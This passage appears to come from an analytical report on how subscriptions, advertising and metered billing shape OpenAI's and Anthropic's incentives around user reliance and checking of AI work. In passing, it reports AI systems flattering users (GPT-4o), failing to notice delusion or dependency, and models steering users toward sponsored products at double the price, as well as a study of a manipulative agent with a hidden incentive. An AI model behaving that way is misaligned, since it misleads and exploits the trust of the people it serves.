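Rachitsky asked Turley about retention figures that people had been sharing, about 90% after one month and 80% after six. Turley would not give numbers but called OpenAI's retention "really exciting". If the figures are roughly right, a tenth of users left in the first month, and then only about 2.3% of the remaining users left each month. Inertia could produce this pattern, because people who have settled into a subscription often keep paying until something prompts them to cancel. However, it isn't clear whether the figures cover subscribers or all users, and free users have nothing to cancel. The pattern could also arise because people who find ChatGPT useless leave first. Rachitsky and Turley also discussed people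 who drift away and come back months later to use ChatGPT more, which inertia can't explain because coming back takes a decision.

Inertia is also a different problem from reliance. A subscriber who has forgotten about ChatGPT still pays $20 a month and costs almost nothing to serve, but she isn't relying on it.

### GPT-4o withdrawn and restored

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and replaced GPT-4o and four other models with it. GPT-5 was less agreeable, and OpenAI acknowledged in the launch announcement that reducing sycophancy can sometimes reduce user satisfaction. Turley told Heath that the company switched all at once to keep ChatGPT simple, because most people found choosing between models confusing. He said cost was not a factor. Subscribers to the $200 Pro plan kept the old models.

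Many others were furious. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit user who wrote, in a post with 10,000 upvotes, that 4o "wasn't just a tool for me" and had helped with anxiety and depression. Heath read Turley a comment from someone who had lost their only friend overnight. Turley said he hadn't wanted to build ChatGPT to be someone's only friend, and called it a side effect worth studying.

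Some complaints were about practical problems rather than lost warmth. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes users whose routines broke because ChatGPT now chose the model for them, and others who announced that they had cancelled in protest. OpenAI has not published how many people cancelled. Sam Altman posted that the mechanism that picks a model for each question had failed for part of launch day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber".

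Altman relented within a day. In the same post, which Willison (2025) reproduces under the date of 8 August, he said that Plus subscribers could keep using 4o and that OpenAI would watch usage when deciding how long to keep it. At first they had to turn on a setting to see the old model. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI then put it in the menu for everyone on a paid plan, from Plus at $20 a month to Pro at $200, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it again. OpenAI did not offer it to free users.

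OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users even though, as Turley told Heath that week, every usage indicator was positive. Turley agreed that running an old model costs money, but he thought a company should build for its most devoted users as well as its average ones, and that chasing short-term metrics ruins products. OpenAI seems to have been responding to subscribers' threats to leave rather than trying to maximize the time people spent on ChatGPT. For a subscription business, listening to customers is hard to distinguish from protecting revenue.

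Three days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI had written that GPT-4o had, in rare cases, failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. The people most upset at losing GPT-4o presumably included some of those it had served worst, and they could get it back for $20 a month. However, losing a confidant overnight could itself hurt someone who was dependent on it, so bringing the model back for a while may have been kinder than keeping it unavailable. Many subscribers also had good reasons to want it, such as creative work they hadn't yet moved to GPT-5.

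### The final withdrawal

OpenAI also changed GPT-5 itself. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* quotes the company as saying that users had found the model too formal, and that GPT-5 would now add small touches such as "Good question". OpenAI said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, giving users 15 days' notice. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use 4o until 3 April inside custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose. Developers could still reach it through OpenAI's programming interface.

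OpenAI's main reason was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. This figure understates the model's popularity among paying users, because free users couldn't choose it. OpenAI did not say what total it was using, but 0.1% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025 would be 800,000 people. That is 4% of the 20 million subscribers Turley had mentioned in August, though there were probably more subscribers by January. At $20 each, they would have been paying $16 million a month.

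Only some of these users would have cancelled, and OpenAI evidently thought it could bear the loss. Users' attachment to a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a company will keep it. But OpenAI had less to lose by then, since it had already built some of what these users liked into its newer models. It says their feedback "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with controls for warmth and enthusiasm. A fairly small group of attached subscribers thus influenced the models everyone else uses. The controls are an improvement for people who just want a pleasant tone, and a setting they choose is easier to defend than flattery they never asked for.

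### The "Code Orange" memo

In October 2025, between the return of GPT-4o and its final withdrawal, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff in the same message that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about it. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

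That goal requires only a small change in behaviour. If the average weekly user opened ChatGPT on three days a week, OpenAI could reach it without new users by raising the average to 3.15 days, or about one extra day every seven weeks. The daily active user figure also counts people, not time, so someone who asks one question adds as much as someone who talks for hours. In that sense, the goal is consistent with Turley's claim that OpenAI doesn't try to increase the time people spend in ChatGPT.

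OpenAI says it wants "healthy engagement". The word "healthy" adds something only if OpenAI excludes some return visits from its count, such as those of a user who comes back every night because ChatGPT agrees that her family is plotting against her. The memo's target for daily users makes no such exclusion. Other goals in the memo may have dealt with safety, but this target gave staff a reason to see the less validating model as a commercial problem.

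Under a subscription, some safeguards also cost OpenAI less than others. Since August 2025, ChatGPT has interrupted long sessions to ask whether it is a good time for a break, with one button to keep chatting and another to say that the chat was helpful. A subscriber who stops after two hours and returns the next day uses less computing and still renews, so the reminder costs little and may save money. Making the model less validating is riskier, because the subscriber may not return. A company that charges a flat fee is therefore likely to be more willing to shorten sessions than to weaken attachment. OpenAI introduced the reminders and the less validating GPT-5 within the same week, and of the two, it later softened GPT-5's manner. In mid-October, Altman posted that the company had been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues. Users can now pick a personality such as "candid",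 "quirky" or "friendly".

### The heaviest users

OpenAI's own evidence on its heaviest users comes from two studies it ran with MIT in the autumn of 2024: a survey of more than 4,000 people and a month-long trial with 981.

The research began because of a new voice mode that sighed, paused for breath and flirted. Outside testers thanked it more often than they had thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI had never studied its users' emotional attachment. In the trial, the researchers randomly assigned people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Participants were supposed to use ChatGPT every day but could largely choose for how long.

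Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that voice made no difference, which surprised the researchers. The trial assigned voice at random, so this is reasonable evidence that voice did not cause much harm or benefit on average over a month. The link between heavy use and worse mental and social outcomes is only a correlation in both the trial and the survey. Unhappiness may lead to heavy use, or something else, such as a divorce, may cause both.

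The heaviest users' conversations also had more emotional content, sometimes including pet names and discussions of whether the AI was conscious. Heavy use in the study is therefore less likely to have mostly meant long days of coding, but this doesn't settle which came first. To find out, researchers would have to vary the amount of use. OpenAI could do this fairly easily by showing its break reminders to a random half of the people who have long sessions, then asking both groups a few months later how they are doing.

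After GPT-5 came out, OpenAI's safety team analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Out of 800 million users, that would be 1.2 million and 560,000 people. Mental health professionals told the Times that OpenAI may be understating the risk, because 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking.

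OpenAI could afford to lose all of the 1.2 million. Protecting them has a high commercial cost because it means making the model less validating for everyone, including the many people who enjoy some warmth and come to no harm from it. Better detection of users in distress, which OpenAI says its October 2025 update provided, reduces this conflict because the assistant can change its behaviour only where it needs to.

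### What OpenAI's usage data can show

OpenAI now publishes figures on how ChatGPT use changes over time, under the name Signals. Its *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people sent 50% more messages a day than at first and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The data come from a random 0.1% of accounts created between mid-October 2025 and the start of May 2026, on free and paid individual plans. OpenAI left out under-18s, banned users and people who sent nothing in their first 28 days.

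The 50% figure compares each user's messages over the latest 28 days with those in the first 28. OpenAI does not explain how it counts people who leave, which could turn the increase into a decrease. For example, suppose four new users each send four messages a day. Six months later, two have left, one still sends four and one sends eight. The average among those who remain is six, an increase of 50%. If the two who left count as zero, the average is three, a decrease of 25%.

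The doubling in kinds of task is weaker evidence than it seems. OpenAI sorts messages into 53 categories and counts every category a person has ever used, so the number never falls. Someone who asks about a tax form in January and a wedding speech in May has broadened her use by this measure, even if she never does either again. Since the data end on 31 May 2026, only people who joined by the end of November 2025 had been users for six months. Several new models arrived in that time, which alone might have increased their use.

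If the growth is real, better models and people discovering new uses could plausibly explain it. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of its 2025 usage study, attributed similar growth to both. The spread into new tasks is some evidence for this, since a person hooked on late-night conversations would be more likely to send more messages of the same kind. But overreliance can spread to new tasks as well. A user who has had ten good recipes from ChatGPT may start asking it about drug interactions and check those answers just as little.

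More messages can mean worse service if a user has to ask three times to get a usable answer. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages up to September 2026 by topic, whether they concern work, and whether the user is asking for information, requesting a piece of work or expressing herself. These categories don't show whether the answer was right, whether the user checked it, or whether she could still have managed without it.

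OpenAI could investigate at least some of this. Turley told Heath that the company would keep advising people to double-check answers until ChatGPT was provably more reliable than human experts in every domain. To see whether people follow that advice, OpenAI could sample answers it knows to be wrong and compare how often new and long-standing users question them. If people question them less often the longer they stay, part of what the company counts as deepening use is growing overreliance.

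## Advertising in ChatGPT

In August 2025, Nick Turley said that OpenAI had no particular incentive to maximise time spent in ChatGPT because people who like the product subscribe. Most people who like it, however, do not subscribe. Five months later, OpenAI announced that it would show adverts to people on the free plan and on Go, a cheaper $8-a-month subscription. OpenAI can now earn money from users who never pay, whenever they ask about something a company sells.

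### From a US test to 89 countries

OpenAI announced its plan to test adverts in ChatGPT on 16 January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the test began on 9 February with logged-in American adults on the Free and Go plans. Subscribers to Plus, Pro and the business and education plans saw no adverts. Free users could also avoid them by accepting fewer messages a day.

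In late March, OpenAI announced advertising pilots in Canada, Australia and New Zealand. By 11 August it had launched adverts in the UK, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Advertisers had paid per thousand views, but in May OpenAI let them pay per click instead and began opening a tool that lets businesses buy adverts themselves (OpenAI, *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, 2026).

On 31 August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) announced an annualised run rate of $1 billion for advertising, with adverts available in more than 40 countries. The run rate in March had been $100 million, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*. A run rate projects recent revenue over a full year, so OpenAI had not yet earned $1 billion from adverts. The Daily Upside reports that in April the company expected to earn $2.5 billion from them in 2026. EMARKETER thinks the announcement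 brings that target closer, but it still looks a long way off. If OpenAI had earned less than $500 million from adverts by the end of August, which seems likely given how recently they had started, it would need over $2 billion in the last four months of the year, about six times the August pace.

Adverts bring in little money per user. A billion dollars a year is about 8 cents a month for each of ChatGPT's billion weekly users, although many of them paid for an ad-free plan or lived where there were no adverts yet. Character.ai was earning about 21 cents a month per monthly user from adverts at the time. A Plus subscriber paying $20 a month brings in as much as 240 average users do through adverts.

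OpenAI next changed where adverts appear. On 5 October, its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format built around product pictures. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that testing would begin in the US later that month, with the adverts at first appearing while ChatGPT generates an image. Schoon (2026), in *ChatGPT is adding new ads*, describes this as bringing adverts to the processing time between prompts. Until then they had come after the answer. Showing adverts during the wait gives a company slightly less reason to shorten it, though users who get tired of waiting can leave.

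By 22 October the programme had reached 89 countries, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

### How the system picks an advert

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT what to cook for a dinner party. One system writes the recipes while another looks for an advert to put below them. EconoTimes describes the second system step by step:

1. It turns the conversation into search queries and into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its meaning, and uses them to find adverts that might fit.
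2. A language model trained for the job interprets the chat and nominates candidates.
3. Separate checks assess whether each candidate is eligible, relevant and likely to get a response. Filters apply the advertiser's targeting and budget and remove duplicates.
4. An auction decides which advert wins and what the advertiser pays.
5. A last check drops adverts that are unsuitable or that arrive too late to display.

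Another model then writes a neutral introduction to the advert. If the advertising system breaks down, the user still gets her recipes.

If the user has left personalisation on, the system draws on their past chats, ChatGPT's memory of them and their responses to earlier adverts, as well as the current chat. Advertisers can add "context hints" describing conversations in which their product would be relevant, but a hint doesn't guarantee that their advert will appear in those conversations.

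OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a help page for advertisers, describes the auction as second-price and weighted by relevance. The page gives no formula, but such auctions usually multiply each bid by the advert's relevance, and the highest score wins. Suppose a meal-kit company bids $5 a click and the system rates its advert's relevance at 0.2, while a grocer bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5. Their scores are 1.0 and 1.5, so the grocer wins despite bidding less. It pays only what it needed to match the meal-kit company's score, which is 1.0/0.5 = $2 a click. Weighting by relevance helps both the user, who sees groceries she might want, and OpenAI, which earns nothing from an advert sold by the click if nobody clicks on it.

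OpenAI recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3–5 per click. If advertisers paid $3 on average, the August pace would mean about 28 million clicks a month, or one for every 36 weekly users.

Advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and not users' chats, chat history, memories or personal details. In an interview with AI Ad Economy, *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions*, OpenAI's Asad Awan gives this as one reason the company matches adverts to conversations itself, since matching requires reading the conversation and advertisers can't do that. An advertiser can still draw conclusions from a click. If it wrote a context hint about moving house, someone who clicks that advert is probably moving house. Advertisers can also send OpenAI data on what people bought after clicking, which the system uses to choose later adverts.

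### What OpenAI promises and what outsiders can check

OpenAI published five principles for advertising in ChatGPT in January. Adverts should support its mission by paying for wider access. They do not influence ChatGPT's answers and are always labelled and separate from them. Conversations stay private from advertisers. Users can turn off personalisation, clear their advertising data or pay for a plan without adverts. Finally, OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT and puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. It also withholds adverts from accounts it knows or predicts belong to under-18s, and from conversations on sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health and politics.

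The promise about answers matters most, because models are easy to steer. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) starts from an earlier experiment by Wu and colleagues on 23 leading models, most of which recommended a sponsored flight at roughly twice the price of the alternative when an operator's instructions gently nudged them to. A customer who trusted such an assistant would pay double and think she had taken good advice. (As the paper's title suggests, users can defeat the steering with a short prompt that asks for a table.)

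Awan told Search Engine Land that ChatGPT's model has no information about when adverts are present and can't refer to them unless the user asks about one. Together with the separate code described by EconoTimes, that would rule out the kind of nudge Wu and colleagues tested. Users can't inspect the code, so outsiders can confirm only the visible parts, such as whether OpenAI labels its adverts, where it puts them and whether they appear next to a question about depression. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) reports a large-scale analysis of who sees the adverts.

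Outsiders could test indirectly whether advertising influences ChatGPT's answers by asking the same thousand shopping questions from free and Plus accounts and counting how often it names brands that advertise. A higher count on the free plan would be suspicious, but the plans can also use different models, which might explain the gap. The test would miss any bias common to every plan.

Such a tilt could arise even if the model had no information about adverts. In April 2025, OpenAI picked a flattering version of GPT-4o partly because its users came back more often. If the company compared two versions today and kept the one whose users brought in more advertising money, it might well choose the version that more often steers conversations towards something to buy. OpenAI says it optimises answers for what is most helpful, and there is no evidence that it selects models this way. But the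 separation it describes covers how adverts reach users, not how the company chooses its models, so readers have to trust the company on that point.

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is sceptical of OpenAI's assurances because technology companies have often put advertising revenue ahead of their ethics. It cites internal projections, obtained by The Information, of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. The projected loss gives OpenAI a motive to depart from its rules, but doesn't show that the company has done so.

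The ban on adverts near health topics is also narrower than it sounds, because it restricts which conversations can carry adverts but not which companies can advertise. OpenAI's October announcement named WeightWatchers and the wellness brand Dose among its customers, and an advert for either could presumably appear below a salad recipe.

### More chats, more disclosure and less comparison

For now, OpenAI seems to have a fairly weak incentive to encourage more ChatGPT conversations just to create more places for adverts. In most campaigns, advertisers pay by the click or aim for outcomes such as purchases, so OpenAI may earn less from three hours of chat about a novel than from one question about running shoes. It should earn nothing from conversations about loneliness if its ban on adverts near mental health topics works. OpenAI's revenue chief, Denise Dresser, told AdExchanger that the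 company wants to be judged by whether its adverts help people get things done.

OpenAI also seems to have more ad space in ChatGPT than it can sell. The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space* reports agreements with two companies whose software advertisers already use to place adverts elsewhere. While space goes unsold, extra conversations on subjects that few advertisers want add computing costs but little income. If the deals fill the unsold space, extra conversations will be worth more to OpenAI.

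The incentive to get users to disclose more is stronger. On its page for advertisers, OpenAI promotes the "richer context" that people share in ChatGPT. Someone looking for a mattress might type three words into Google but tell ChatGPT about her back, her budget and her new flat. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* argues that this gives chatbots a wider choice of adverts than search engines, which work from keywords, or online shops, which know only what people do in the shop. The same details improve the answer, so a company also has good reasons to encourage users to share them. Users can't easily tell which details ChatGPT needed for the answer and which were useful only for the advert. If they turn off personalisation, the system can use only the current chat to choose adverts.

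The incentive most directly relevant to overreliance is to get shoppers to buy without comparing. When a campaign aims at purchases, OpenAI's system tries to find the people most likely to buy, using sales data that advertisers send back. Some of these people are likely to buy because the product suits them, and others because they don't compare prices. A system trained on purchases would have trouble telling the two groups apart, and OpenAI has no financial reason to make it try.

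In its October announcement, OpenAI cited a finding by the measurement company WorkMagic that adverts in ChatGPT caused a statistically significant rise in purchases of Dose. OpenAI also reported that an online shop had earned three times what it spent on adverts. OpenAI sells the advertising and chose favourable cases. These results suggest that people act on the adverts they see, but don't show whether customers were glad they did.

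### When the advert can talk

How much users still compare products for themselves depends on what adverts are allowed to do. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose a product using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had randomly marked one product in five as sponsored, so random choices would be sponsored 20% of the time. When the search page listed sponsored products first, people chose one 22.4% of the time. When the chatbot only listed them first, people chose one 26.8% of the time, which was not significantly higher. When the chatbot argued for the sponsored products, many more people chose them, even if it labelled them as sponsored.

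OpenAI's original format, an advert under a finished answer, resembles the placement that had little effect in the experiment. This is the best evidence that the format does little to exploit people's trust in ChatGPT, but the experiment tested only a single choice, and a small effect across a billion users could still redirect a lot of money.

OpenAI has since begun testing Sponsored Agents, which are closer to persuasion. Introduced in September in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, they are chatbots sponsored by a business that people can talk to after clicking on an advert. The promise that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers doesn't protect users here, because the sponsored agent isn't ChatGPT and is meant to sell a product. The Next Web (2026) had pointed out in April that a conversational advert imitates the interface people came to ChatGPT to use.

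A sponsored agent could be an improvement for someone who wants to know whether a sofa fits through a 75 cm door. Most people allow for the fact that a shop assistant works for the shop, but users may be less wary of a sales agent they reached from an assistant they trust. The experiment's result with labelled products adds to that concern.

### Two models of how many adverts to show

The two economic models mentioned earlier examine what restrains a company that sells adverts.

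Ji and colleagues model a company without rivals that offers several plans, each with its own quality, advertising and price. Users differ only in how much they value quality, which they know and the company doesn't. Someone who values quality at *θ* gets

*θq*(1 − *δα*) − *T*

from a plan with quality *q*, price *T* and an amount of advertising *α* between 0 and 1. Here *δ* is the share of the quality that full advertising destroys, because sponsorship makes the advice less useful or less credible, or because users withhold things they don't want an advertiser to benefit from. Better answers cost more to produce, but they also raise what the adverts earn.

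Suppose, using invented numbers, that full advertising halves quality and earns the company 0.2 for each unit of quality plus a fixed 0.05, and that the value users place on quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the company could sell only subscriptions, it would offer nothing useful to the half of users who value quality least, because if it offered a decent cheap plan, the others would switch to it from the expensive one. With adverts, only the bottom 30% get nothing useful. The next 40% get a plan with full advertising and are better off than with subscriptions alone.

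The top 30% of users are worse off. About half of them get a plan with some adverts and lower quality. The rest keep the same ad-free service but pay 3–5% more, because the plans below theirs are now less attractive alternatives. In total, users get about 8% less from the service than they would without adverts.

With these values, a complete ban is better for users than no limit. Ji and colleagues identify other settings in which a moderate cap on adverts is better than either. A cap makes the cheaper plans more useful, which forces the company to charge premium users less. But the company improves the cheaper plans partly because better answers bring in more advertising revenue. A ban removes that incentive and can again leave some people with nothing useful. The best cap depends on how much adverts worsen the service and how much they earn, and nobody has measured either for ChatGPT.

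Zhang and colleagues leave quality aside and model one question at a time. Each time a non-subscriber asks a question, the company decides whether to include an advert. The user then either reads the answer or goes elsewhere, for example to a rival. In their model, good experiences without adverts make her more likely to stay and, after enough of them, to subscribe. Adverts make her more likely to leave, but they can also lead her to subscribe to avoid them.

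Ignoring subscriptions, if an advert earns 2 cents and a user will bring in another $20 if she stays, the company should show the advert only if it raises the chance that she leaves for good by less than one in 1,000. In the simulations, companies that showed many adverts made more money at first, but later lost users and gained fewer subscribers. Cutting back afterwards did not recover these losses. The case for leaving adverts out was stronger when companies had rivals.

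Neither model accounts for misplaced trust. In Ji and colleagues' model, users know how much adverts have degraded the service and won't pay for quality they don't receive. In Zhang and colleagues' model, users may leave because adverts put them off, but they never stay because they failed to notice that an advert misled them. So in both models, an advert that harms the user costs the company something. In practice, a user who buys an overpriced mattress and feels well advised costs the company nothing, so the models probably overstate how far the company's self-interest protects users. They are more reliable for adverts that users merely find annoying.

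### What adverts do to trust

A company that sells recommendations needs people to believe them, so it has a reason to protect its credibility. The research from 2026 mostly supports this, at least where people can see the commercial motive. In the experiment on advertising labels that Ji and colleagues cite, the label lowered trust because it made the AI seem less neutral. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) cites a finding by Farmer and Harding that explicit signs of a profit motive can make people willing to pay less for a product recommended by an AI than for one recommended by a human. The paper presents findings like this as a reason a general adviser might avoid selling on commission.

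In March, OpenAI reported that the adverts had no impact on its measures of consumer trust and said that few people dismissed the adverts. In August, it described its measures of trust, relevance and experience as still strong. It has not said what the trust measures are. Steady trust is reassuring only if it is deserved, since a skilfully misled user would report no loss of trust either.

Manipulation reduces trust once people learn of it. In an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to an AI agent with a hidden incentive, and some had an interface that exposed its manipulative tactics. Those with the interface rated the advice 0.67 standard deviations more biased than those without it. After the researchers revealed the agent's incentive to everyone, both groups trusted AI in general less than they had before the study.

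The conversation alone may not have had this effect, because the researchers took the second measurement after telling everyone what the agent had been doing. People who hadn't noticed anything might otherwise have gone on trusting it. The result also suggests that if a company were caught manipulating its users, its competitors would lose some trust too, so each company has less reason to protect trust than the industry as a whole does.

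OpenAI has a commercial interest in users trusting ChatGPT's answers. This gives it a strong reason not to mix adverts visibly with answers, which it has avoided, but a weaker reason to avoid changes that users can't see. Its plans may make adverts harder to distinguish from answers, because it wants businesses to interact with users in "more native ways", and native adverts are ones that fit in with the content around them.

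### Meta, Anthropic and a proposed ban for minors

Ji and colleagues note that Meta uses people's conversations with its AI features to personalise adverts across its apps. Someone who talks to Meta's assistant about hiking may then see adverts for boots on Instagram. Meta can therefore earn money from the chat without putting an advert in it. It has less need for users to act on the assistant's suggestions, but just as much reason to want them to talk about themselves. This may also do less damage to the assistant's reputation, since a user who sees the adverts an hour later may not connect them with the chat. If she doesn't make that connection, it is harder for her to decide what to keep private.

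Anthropic refuses to carry adverts in Claude. Zhang and colleagues describe the company as strictly ad-free, and The Next Web reports that it ran Super Bowl commercials implicitly contrasting Claude with ChatGPT. The commercials made the absence of adverts a selling point, as one would expect if users can switch to another assistant. They also made the policy more embarrassing to reverse. The policy costs Anthropic the advertising revenue that free users could have brought in. The company still has incentives of its own, because it needs subscribers to renew and earns more when businesses use more tokens.

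OpenAI argues that adverts fund access for people who can't or won't subscribe. Ji and colleagues' model partly supports this, since the users who gain from adverts are the ones a subscription-funded company would have neglected. Free users would also lose most from a general ban.

The proposal before the US Congress is narrower. According to Ji and colleagues, Senator Edward Markey questioned seven major AI companies in 2026 about their advertising safeguards and introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbot adverts to minors. OpenAI already aims not to show adverts to under-18s, so for ChatGPT the bill would mainly make that policy a legal duty. The policy depends on users giving their age honestly or on OpenAI guessing it from how they use their accounts, so a 15-year-old who passes for an adult can still see adverts.

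## Anthropic's usage-based revenue and the checking of AI work

A business that pays Anthropic by the token pays more when it gives Claude more work. Anthropic's income comes from this metered use and from subscriptions, and Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no sign in the company's share prospectus that it plans to sell adverts. Anthropic therefore needs people to give Claude work, but doesn't need them to linger in a chat. Somebody then has to check what Claude produces or decide not to.

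### Where the money comes from

Anthropic filed its prospectus, the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later in an amended version, the *S-1/A-1*. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had closed the offering of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, or about $93.5 billion.

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) attributes about 80% of that, or $13.1 billion, to enterprise customers who pay for what they consume. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) describes the same 80% as usage-based sales, so that share may include some individual developers who pay by the token. Third-quarter revenue was another $16.96 billion, and the mix changed little. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, puts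 consumption at 79% of revenue for the first nine months and subscriptions at 21%.

Most of the growth seems to come from customers Anthropic already had. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports net revenue retention of about 900% at the end of September. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same group spent a year earlier, counting those who left as zero. At 900%, the group was spending about nine times as much. Anthropic's total third-quarter revenue grew about twelvefold over the year, from $1.38 billion to $16.96 billion. If the 900% applies to quarterly revenue, the older customers accounted for about $12.4 billion of the latest total, or nearly three-quarters.

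That doesn't mean each engineer relies on Claude nine times as much, because a customer may have given Claude to more of its staff, or may be a software company that builds Claude into its own product and has gained users. The five largest customers bring in about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, according to Sacra, so a few such companies could move the average a lot. Programmers probably account for much of the spending, because enterprise users who don't write code cost their employers less than $75 a month on average, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*.

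Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can leave its suppliers. Kahn reports that many contracts let customers reduce or stop their use with little or no notice. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, the analyst Rolfes calls the revenue repeatable but not necessarily contractual. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. Sacra reports that $69.8 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September. Four more quarters like the third would bring in $67.8 billion, which wouldn't cover those payments even before wages. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit before the share sale, so it is in no immediate danger. But it acknowledges in its prospectus that it must grow rapidly to meet its commitments.

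The commitments also make each extra job more attractive to Anthropic. It owes much of the money whether or not customers use the computers, so running one more job on idle capacity costs it very little. The incentive weakens when the capacity is full. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which cost significantly more than its long-term contracts and was the main reason for its $567 million operating loss.

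Anthropic has been encouraging businesses to sign multi-year contracts with a fixed minimum spend in exchange for cheaper tokens. Until a customer reaches the minimum, an extra job brings Anthropic no additional revenue, as under a flat subscription. Anthropic then benefits from heavy use mainly when the customer exceeds the minimum or agrees to a higher one in the next contract.

### What a coding agent costs

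Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent. A developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the relevant files, edits them, runs tests and returns the changes for her to approve. This takes a series of calls to the model. The model keeps nothing between calls, so each call must include the conversation so far, and the customer pays for that text again.

Sacra lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens, which the model reads, and $20 per million output tokens, which it writes. Sonnet 5.5, a faster and less capable model, costs half as much. Fable 5.1, which Anthropic offers for demanding, long-running projects, costs two and a half times as much as Opus.

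Suppose a bug fix takes 20 calls. (The prices are real, but the rest of the example is invented.) The first call contains 2,000 tokens of instructions. Each call then adds 4,000 tokens to the conversation, half of them written by the model and half from files and test results. The model therefore reads 2,000 tokens in the first call, 6,000 in the second and 78,000 in the twentieth. Over *n* calls, it reads 2,000*n*² tokens and writes 2,000*n*. With Opus 5.5, 20 calls cost

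reading: 800,000 tokens × $4 per million = $3.20

writing: 40,000 tokens × $20 per million = $0.80

for a total of $4.00. The same job would cost $2 with Sonnet and $10 with Fable.

If the agent needed 40 calls instead, it would read four times as much and the bill would be $14.40. Real bills are lower and rise less steeply because Anthropic discounts input that it reuses, which is known as prompt caching. Enterprise customers also pay a monthly fee per user. Developers on a flat plan such as Claude Pro, at $20 a month, pay nothing extra for the bug fix unless they exceed the plan's limits.

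### What each kind of checking earns

The table shows five outcomes of this bug fix. The developer costs her employer $80 an hour, would need two hours to fix the bug herself, and takes five minutes to describe it to Claude. She needs another 25 minutes to review Claude's changes carefully. When a second copy of Opus 5.5 reviews them instead, it reads 150,000 tokens and writes 10,000.

| What happens | Anthropic receives | Developer's time costs |
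|---|---|---|
| She fixes the bug without Claude | $0 | $160 |
| Claude fixes it and she accepts the changes unread | $4.00 | $7 |
| Claude fixes it and she reviews the changes | $4.00 | $40 |
| Claude fixes it and a second model reviews the changes | $4.80 | $7 |
| Claude gets it wrong and starts again | $8.00 | $13 |

Anthropic's clearest gain comes from her delegating the job in the first place. After that, reviewing the work herself doesn't lower the bill, and having a second model review it adds 20%. Doing the job twice doubles the bill, so Anthropic can earn more from bad work than from good work, at least until the customer notices how often it pays twice. Anthropic also gets $8.00 if her own review finds a mistake and she sends the job back.

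Human review reduces Anthropic's revenue because the user could have spent that time delegating more jobs. Suppose a developer spends an eight-hour day delegating bug fixes to agents, several of which can work at once. If she spends five minutes delegating each fix and *r* minutes reviewing it, and Anthropic charges *p* dollars per job, it receives 480*p*/(5 + *r*) dollars a day.

| Review of each job | Jobs per day | Anthropic receives per day |
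|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes by the developer | 16 | $64 |
| 5 minutes by the developer | 48 | $192 |
| None | 96 | $384 |
| Second model only | 96 | $461 |

The last two rows are extreme, since few companies have 96 bugs worth fixing per developer each day. But as long as useful jobs are waiting for the developer's time, Anthropic earns more if she reads less of the AI's work, and it earns the most if she has another model check the work instead.

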